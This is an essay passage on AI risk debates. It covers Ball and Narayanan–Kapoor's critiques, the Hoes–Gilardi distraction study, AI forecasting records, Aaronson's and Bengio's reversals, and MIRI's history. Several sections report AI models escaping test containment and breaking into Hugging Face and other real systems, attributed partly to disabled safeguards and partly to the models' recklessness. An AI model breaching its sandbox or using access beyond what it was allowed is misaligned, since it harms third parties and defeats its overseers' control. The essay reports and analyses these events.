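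The science writer Philip Ball made the complaint again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that both men are sincere but objects that nobody asked Hubinger where his number came from. He wants urgent laws against fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of copyright and political deepfakes. He also cites a suggestion by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, that claims about extinction may conveniently draw attention away from such harms, intentionally or not. Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball adds that the real counter-argument is about framing and has little to do with probabilities,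 because the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do causes harm now, because it leads hospitals and armies to start using AI before it works well enough.

Ball's best example is about blame. In July 2026 OpenAI was giving some models a cybersecurity test when they got past the controls that were meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Many reports described AI that had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. So a story about a rebellious machine drew attention away from a company with poor security. Ball adds that the staff could have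 switched the model off at any time, had they been paying attention. (People who worry about losing control of AI might find that less reassuring than he does.)

Anthropic's experience suggests that both explanations can be true. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its own models had broken into real systems during tests, and at first blamed operational failures more than alignment failures. After finding a fourth case, the company said that botched test set-ups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead.

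Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, gave Hall a better reason to start with security. He concedes that alignment seems much harder than security, and thinks people might get further by improving their security first. This fits Hamming's advice to work on problems one has a way to attack. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, doubts that a network can hold out indefinitely against 10,000 agents working together, and existing defences were developed against human attackers, who need rest as agents do not.

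### The wrong goal

Many AI companies and researchers aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a machine that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal is bad for the field even if nobody mentions extinction. They decline to define AGI because part of their complaint is that researchers haven't agreed on a definition.

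Critics argue that sharing the term "AGI" makes people think they share a goal when they don't. It also leads to bad experiments, because nobody can say what result would count against a vague claim. Calling a system "intelligent" involves judgements about which abilities are worth having, but researchers tend to present these as technical matters. Where those judgements leave the goal open, money and luck determine it. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as one that can generate $100 billion in profits.

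The term "generality debt" describes the habit of putting off decisions about what a tool is for because it will supposedly do everything. The pursuit of AGI also depends on enormous computing power, which shuts out most universities, and it leaves other disciplines and the people AI affects with little say in the goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. This could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They can't rule out that somebody will define AGI better, but they point out that people usually like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which is hard to reconcile with having many goals. They accept that a single goal may be necessary when people have to act together, as on climate change.

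The complaint about vagueness is a good one, and it also applies to much writing about the Singularity. The advice to pursue specific goals directly is weaker, because general systems have sometimes reached specific goals faster. For example, large language models have made it fairly easy to build a translation program. The argument also gives safety researchers no reason to stop. They can worry about what happens if OpenAI reaches its goal even if they don't share it, and OpenAI won't drop that goal because academics have.

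### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for putting present problems first without dismissing AI's power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects society when people use it, and that its use spreads slowly. Factories benefited little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners first had to rebuild them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital program for detecting sepsis looked accurate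 when its makers tested it, then missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned to detect sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. So even if AI research sped up enormously, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, its effects would still depend on how quickly institutions such as hospitals and factories could adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can stay in charge of very capable systems by limiting their power. Companies can audit and monitor the systems, give them only the access they need, and build in circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor give alignment a smaller role because they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

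Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and further observation could settle the matter. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. A 10 per cent estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no measurement can settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine that turns the world into paperclips is possible in practice, because a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

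If AI is a normal technology, the risks that most deserve attention are those that normal technologies bring when people and organisations use them for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, among others. They think these risks are extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten human survival.

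This is a strong argument about what governments should do first, but a weaker guide to what researchers should study, since a researcher could accept all of it and still work on misalignment. Astronomers learned about YR4 by studying it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that research could show whether the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment hold. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal.

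The paperclip example also assumes that a system does its damage after somebody has decided to rely on it. However, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Ordinary security would probably have prevented this, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but the break-in shows that developing AI can be dangerous as well as deploying it.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their answer to his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they say he supports extraordinary restrictions on AI companies because new models can bring dangers that even their developers didn't foresee. They explain that their argument from slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

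To deal with misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could at least partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to use that time to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their weak points, and to screen orders for synthetic biology. They note that much of this would help whether or not an attack involved AI.

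### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans.

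In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

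The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The last column is the p-value, roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses at once.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
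| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

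Only one of these results supports the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in June implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale, so there may still have been a small effect. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

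The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because the experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading five headlines, while Nature's editors were mostly complaining about governments, companies and who gets to speak. A doctoral student who worries about both deepfakes and extinction can still write only one thesis. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

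*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looks for a distraction effect in politics and finds little support for one, because attention to present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. But attention to all AI issues has grown since ChatGPT appeared, and present harms might have received more of it without the talk of extinction. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) seems to get the balance right. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

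### Work that serves both

The AI researcher Kate Crawford called superintelligence a distraction from AI's "very real problems", such as bias. Seth Baum (2016) replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that much of the quarrel was unnecessary, and that people could work on near-term and long-term problems together in at least three ways.

He first wanted AI researchers to stop pursuing technology for its own sake and ask whether it benefits society. Until they do, people worried about biased software and people worried about superintelligence will both struggle to make progress. He also wanted more technical work on problems that occur in AI systems at every level of ability. A military drone that kills civilians while aiming at terrorists and a superintelligence that attacks people while trying to do well on the stock market both cause harm as a side effect of some other goal, and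 nobody knew how to prevent this reliably. Lastly, he wanted governments to learn enough about AI to regulate it. Computer scientists had little tradition of working with governments, and high industry salaries kept experts out of public service.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Campaigners also have a practical reason to address present and catastrophic harms together. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action.

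The recent break-ins fit Baum's proposal well. Working out how to keep an AI agent inside a test environment would help Hugging Face now and may help with much more dangerous agents later.

### Where they compete

Not all work overlaps like this. Studying whether a bank's software treats black applicants unfairly does little to prevent extinction, and proving a theorem about machines that rewrite their own code does little to help those applicants. A department with one post to fill, or a supervisor with funding for one student, has to choose between the two kinds of work. By 2023 some critics thought that students were already choosing badly. *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article from that year on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse".

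Whether a grant for AGI research takes money from present problems depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, the computer scientist Sameer Singh says that resources for AGI and its long-term effects feel as though they are "taking away from the problems that actually matter", such as racist and false output. This can clearly happen when a university or government research council divides a fixed AI budget. But a donor who funds alignment research out of fear of extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. In that case, the grant takes no money from research on biased software, but people who needed the nets go without them, which is a serious loss.

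Narayanan and Kapoor think that addressing present dangers and preparing for superintelligence can require opposite laws. Restricting powerful models to a few closely supervised companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of the present dangers Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid. Encouraging open models that anyone can download spreads power more widely, but makes an uncontrollable system harder to contain if somebody builds one. They doubt that compromise will work, and Baum's proposal doesn't resolve the conflict.

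Some measures appeal to both sides, including transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete US federal action on any of them, and they blamed the delay mainly on the government's poor policymaking in general.

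## Whether its approach could have been predicted

If researchers in 2008 had no way of knowing that the Singularity was getting closer, it was reasonable not to work on it, however things turned out. Several people predicted when it, or the steps towards it, would happen, so we can compare their dates with events.

| Forecaster | Forecast | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
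| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and a surprise if it came after 2030 | Late for 2023, open until 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Aaronson, 2008 | Centuries or millennia of work before human-level AI, barring surprises | He has abandoned it |
| Hanson, 2008 | Whole brain emulation, probably within about half a century | Open until about 2058 |
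| Newman, 2008 | A machine that learns as well as a baby, around 2028 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2009 | AI in one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end | Open |

Most of these forecasts are still open, partly because the forecasters didn't specify what would count. Today's models have proved theorems that no human mathematician had managed to prove, which Vinge might have accepted as superhuman, but they don't exceed people at everything. Hanson's date may yet turn out right, though AI didn't come from copied brains as he expected. Eighteen years is too short to refute Aaronson's forecast of centuries, but AI would have to stall for a very long time for it to come true.

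Sceptics had a good record until recently. Anyone who said "not in the next twenty years" between the Dartmouth conference in 1956 and the end of the century would have been right. But someone could repeat that prediction every year without knowing anything about AI, and repeating it wouldn't help them tell when it was about to become wrong.

The rule that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2009, which uses only the age of the field, does a little better. AI research was then 53 years old, so the rule gave a 76 per cent chance (53/70) that it would need at least 17 more years, and a 24 per cent chance that it would succeed by 2026. That is too low to count as a prediction of success, but high enough that a person who took it seriously wouldn't have ignored the subject.

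### What the experts expected

Katja Grace and others have surveyed AI researchers several times about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Similar surveys had produced a date of 2060 from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2061 from 352 researchers in 2016. The forecast therefore moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which suggests that the researchers were reacting to the same news as everybody else.

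Small changes of wording mattered more than that. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the two answers should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different worry, that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues worked hard to reduce and measure bias, but a survey whose answers depend this much on wording can't be much help to anyone choosing a career.

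*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest long-range results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The panellists considered a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

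People often leave out that "if". Combining the experts' two answers gives very roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80). The question is also about when most of the *panel* will agree, so the date includes the time slow-moving experts take to agree.

Forecasters like these have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on shorter-range questions. AI reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a top score on a hard programming benchmark of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, and it already describes these predictions as substantial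 underestimates.

Panellists surveyed in the spring of 2026 also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

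Another missed forecast was about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include P versus NP. If the chance were the same every year for fifteen years, it would be about 6 per cent a year, since 0.94¹⁵ is roughly 0.4. AI did so in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast was published.

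A list of surprises is a biased sample, because it leaves out whatever AI failed to do on time. Still, the people who expected faster progress did better on measurements like these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts of a group, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, were mostly accurate for benchmarks in AI research. But *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the forecasts for 2025 were too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. One good year on benchmarks is weak evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030.

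Experts and superforecasters haven't changed their minds much about how large AI's impact will be. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 of them rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Individual estimates are much further apart. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who consults the experts today can therefore find support for abandoning their current work immediately or for finishing a long career first.

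Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should be developed may have changed more than their predicted dates. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) reported, four in ten researchers said that people shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent wanted to push ahead. Later in 2025, a University College London team that surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers concluded that most weren't worried about an existential threat (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). By November 2026, more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That looks like a large shift since 2025, but the percentages aren't directly comparable, because a person can oppose going as fast as possible without wanting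 to slow down.

### Aaronson changes his mind

Aaronson reversed his position in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on his blog on 15 September 2026. He first recalls that twenty years earlier, he and most academic computer scientists would have called it wildly implausible that a self-improving superintelligence would emerge from some hacker's basement and take over the world without warning. If anything like that was coming, they would have expected to see signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Problem. They would have said that was the time to panic, and that they didn't want to be bothered before then.

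Agents later broke out of containment, most famously when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face. A few weeks after that, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It builds on an approach by two human mathematicians, and people are still arguing about who deserves credit for the rest. Aaronson sees the first signs of the Singularity's approach in AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. He thinks the signs grew stronger with language models and coding agents, and became strongest in the summer and autumn of 2026.

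He describes his new position as the conservative, sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated for what has happened since, and writes it as a scream made of a long string of capital As.

He thinks the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. His thirteen-year-old daughter joked that she has about two weeks left to become a mathematician, and he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

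He has no patience with people who say each new achievement doesn't count and that they'll reconsider after the next one. His own test is whether he would have agreed twenty years ago, if sent the news of the past few weeks, that it looked like the start of a Singularity. He is sure he would have, and he doesn't think he is allowed to change the criteria now.

Aaronson grants that the people who warned about AI can seem like a cult, and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he says nobody has to take their prophecy on trust any more, because what they predicted is now front-page news. He compares this to evangelical Christians in Texas who seem to be telling him, as a Jew, that he needn't accept Christ until after Christ has returned. He concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes, that Aaronson himself and most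 of his readers were wrong, and that he will probably ask himself why for the rest of his life.

This is an honest and rather moving reversal, but his test isn't as strict as it sounds. He listed the warning signs from memory, and the list fits the events of 2026 suspiciously well. In his 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky he named much vaguer signs, AI at the level of an ant and then of a frog. One of the signs also arrived in a milder form than he remembers predicting. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports three major cases of agents escaping their test environments by September and, like Ball, objects to calling them "rogue". The models that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous, but their goal wasn't strange. They were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set them.

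People are also sometimes right to change the criteria. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. If somebody had sent him the news of Deep Blue's victory in 1997, he would have concluded by Aaronson's test that general AI had arrived. It hadn't, and chess turned out to need less intelligence than he had supposed. The same may be true of mathematics, but that explanation is harder to believe when the same kind of model also writes software and breaks into computer networks, which Deep Blue couldn't do.

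### Bengio's explanation

Aaronson is a theorist who watched machine learning from outside, which may explain his surprise. Yoshua Bengio, however, helped invent deep learning. In an open letter to AI researchers, published by the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) says that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he believed what he needed to in order to continue. He told himself that if the catastrophic risks were real, they were "a remote problem", and that others would find solutions in time.

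ChatGPT changed his mind. He realised that very capable systems that nobody knew how to control were much closer than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risk. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

In 2023 Aaronson blamed himself for demanding proof only from people who expected dramatic change. Bengio blames his own wishful thinking, which suggests that better evidence might not have helped. Both also left the problem to others, Aaronson because he thought they were already saying whatever was worth saying. If most qualified people think this way, very few will work on the problem.

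Bengio wrote the letter to persuade people to leave the leading AI companies, so he has some reason to stress how easily researchers deceive themselves. Motivated reasoning can also affect people who have spent twenty years warning about superintelligence, or who raise money to prevent it, because they have something to lose if the danger turns out to be remote.

### What one surprise can show

Aaronson's forecast failed, but that doesn't show he reasoned badly. His other example of a hard problem in 2008 was how to stop death, and his advice to look for easier questions first still seems right for that problem. Enthusiasts at the time also hoped to upload human brains, and people who spent their careers on something else haven't missed anything yet. A person who dismisses twenty ambitious claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, should expect to be wrong about one of them. So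 a single miss is weak evidence against the habit of dismissing such claims.

The arrival of today's AI is strong evidence against Aaronson's confidence that the Singularity was remote. In 2009 he thought a few thousand years was a reasonable estimate. Suppose, generously, that this left a 1 per cent chance of AI as capable as today's by 2026. The rule that uses only the age of the field gave about 24 per cent. Such AI now exists, which favours the rule over his estimate by 24 to 1. This is evidence against his timeline but hardly affects his advice about prerequisite problems, which he could have combined with a far shorter timeline. His caveat about black swans was the best part of the forecast, but he should have given it a probability.

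Yudkowsky should be judged the same way, because his success is also a single outcome. He was right that the problem was urgent, and the experts who thought it was far away were wrong. But the AI that alarmed Aaronson in 2026 came from large companies that had been releasing steadily stronger models in public for years, not from nine people in a basement. Aaronson's colleagues in 2006 were right that there would be plenty of warning signs.

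The feedback loop that Good and Yudkowsky described may still arrive. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, says that AI designing better AI was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the abilities of today's systems make it seem plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automatic tests and data centres could form the loop together, so no single program would have to rewrite its own code. But nobody has yet demonstrated a loop that is reliable, sustained and highly autonomous.

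Yudkowsky was right about urgency and, so far, at least partly wrong about how AI would develop. This matters in practice. Somebody who expects a stranger to make the breakthrough in a basement will want to solve the theory first, but somebody who expects a few enormous companies to get there in stages can also try to inspect, regulate or work for them.

### When to change careers

Even if nobody could predict the date, a researcher could have decided in advance what would make her change direction. Aaronson's two signs were hard to mistake, but they come late. If she needed about five years to learn a new field and produce something useful in it, moving after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 would have given her results by 2021, and moving when ChatGPT appeared, as Bengio did, would give her results in late 2027. If she waited for a Millennium Problem to be solved, she'll have them in 2031, which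 the forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 think will probably be too late to matter. If the median expert's date of 2050 is right, she would still have nearly twenty years left.

Aaronson himself went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, four years before the Navier–Stokes proof, without waiting for his signs. Waiting until a Millennium Problem was solved was never a good rule for choosing a career, even for someone who sincerely believed in it.

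Smaller signs can add up. Suppose she starts with a 10 per cent chance that dangerous AI will arrive within twenty years, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then sees something four times likelier if it will than if it won't. The odds become 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. A second sign of the same strength makes them 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, and a third 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. None of the three is conclusive, but by the time a spectacular fourth sign arrives, she has little left to learn from it. (This overstates the effect if the signs share a cause. AlphaGo and the language models both relied on large neural networks and a lot of computing power, so the second surprise should have moved her less than the first.)

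AlphaGo alone was a weak sign, since computers had beaten people at games before and Go has fixed rules. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were a stronger sign. GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, and it could do many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Anyone could see that the next model would be bigger. A researcher who took this as her signal had about six years' more notice than one who waited for Navier–Stokes, and she didn't need to believe in an intelligence explosion or trust anyone's predicted date.

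Another sign is the pattern in a forecaster's mistakes. Stephanie Chan, one of the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every few months she has been surprised by how fast the technology advances, "no matter how often I update my predictions". A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised in both directions. Someone who is nearly always surprised in the same direction should move their forecast further than the latest news alone would justify. The experts whose average rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale after a year of such surprises probably didn't move enough.

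Even specialists revised their views in 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Those still waiting could watch for the automation of AI research. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that people at the top companies worry more about automating their own jobs than any others. The AI Futures Project has a usable test for an important step toward this automation, which is whether the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecast dates for this step have become slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But a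 sign that arrives when AI is about to take over the research leaves people very little time to retrain.

Governments can also wait for a sign if they have prepared a response. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected warning events to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two months earlier, Chan and the other 1,170 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had warned that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to restrain it.

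## Whether early work on the problem achieved anything

Some people began trying to make superintelligence safe in the early 2000s, when nobody had what Hamming would have called a reasonable attack on the problem. Their record is the closest thing we have to an experiment on whether the problem is tractable. If they achieved something, research on a technology can be useful before the technology exists. If they didn't, Aaronson may have been right to leave the subject alone in 2008, even though he was wrong about how much time there was.

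### An institute that reversed its aim

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to MIRI's (2024) account of its own history, he decided this was completely wrong when he first looked into what would make such a machine friendly. By about 2003 the institute had turned to that problem instead.

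This was a real result, although it mainly corrected the institute's own mistake. The institute existed to speed up AI, and it found through argument alone that this might be the wrong goal, which no experiment on the computers of 2003 could have shown.

The institute did little technical research for the next ten years. It wrote for the public, ran conferences called the Singularity Summit, and built up communities interested in rationality and in risks to human survival. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the institute's work and credited it with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention.

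### Karnofsky's critique

Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking GiveWell, which evaluates charities, to assess it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), one of GiveWell's founders, explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend it. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but that the institute's work would probably make no difference, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger.

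Karnofsky first objected to the plan of working out a theory of friendliness and then building a machine based on it. Because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the machine was safe. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who drew a comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades learning how to prove that their schemes are secure, and they still sometimes find that a proof was wrong or relied on the wrong definition of security.

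His second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out its own plans. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, since nearly all software was. He added that a very capable tool might help so much with the problem of friendliness that nobody would need the earlier theory.

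Third, he thought the institute was preparing for one specific future, in which AI jumps suddenly to superhuman ability. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

The institute didn't impress him either. It had few notable endorsements and no clear goals that anyone could hold it to, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

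Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, largely accepted the criticisms of its past competence but denied that its case depended on a sudden jump. The institute wanted to train people who could work out what would go wrong with any AI design, and he thought they would be useful whichever design came first.

In reply to the point about tools, Yudkowsky argued that a program that gives advice has to choose which advice to give, so somebody has to define good advice. If the program chooses answers by how much people like the results, it may tell them things that are false. Choosing answers by how well people understand them causes other problems. He also pointed out that AI researchers had proposed many "obvious" solutions to the problem, and that hardly any of them had proposed this one.

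The institute's later history supports Karnofsky's first objection. His second has not held up. Companies first sold language models as tools that answer questions, but then turned them into agents because customers wanted the work done and not just described. His third was half right. The institute's theory has had little influence on how companies train AI, but the problem it was meant to solve is now a major concern for those companies.

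By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had changed his mind about much of this. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of good counterarguments. He then moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. They mostly had no particular reason for dismissing the risk, but weren't interested in it or didn't want to appear unserious. He had expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its warm reception surprised him. He also lost most of his confidence in tools, because the methods then making progress seemed better suited to building agents and produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect.

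Karnofsky concluded that no field of experts on the subject existed. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he also says that he used to be pessimistic about any project without feedback, but that the history of philanthropy showed him many cases of people doing great good mainly by thinking ahead. So the early writing on AI risk eventually helped win over one of its most careful critics, who then had a great deal of money to direct. This took about eight years, and other people's reactions to a book seem to have persuaded him more than the original arguments did.

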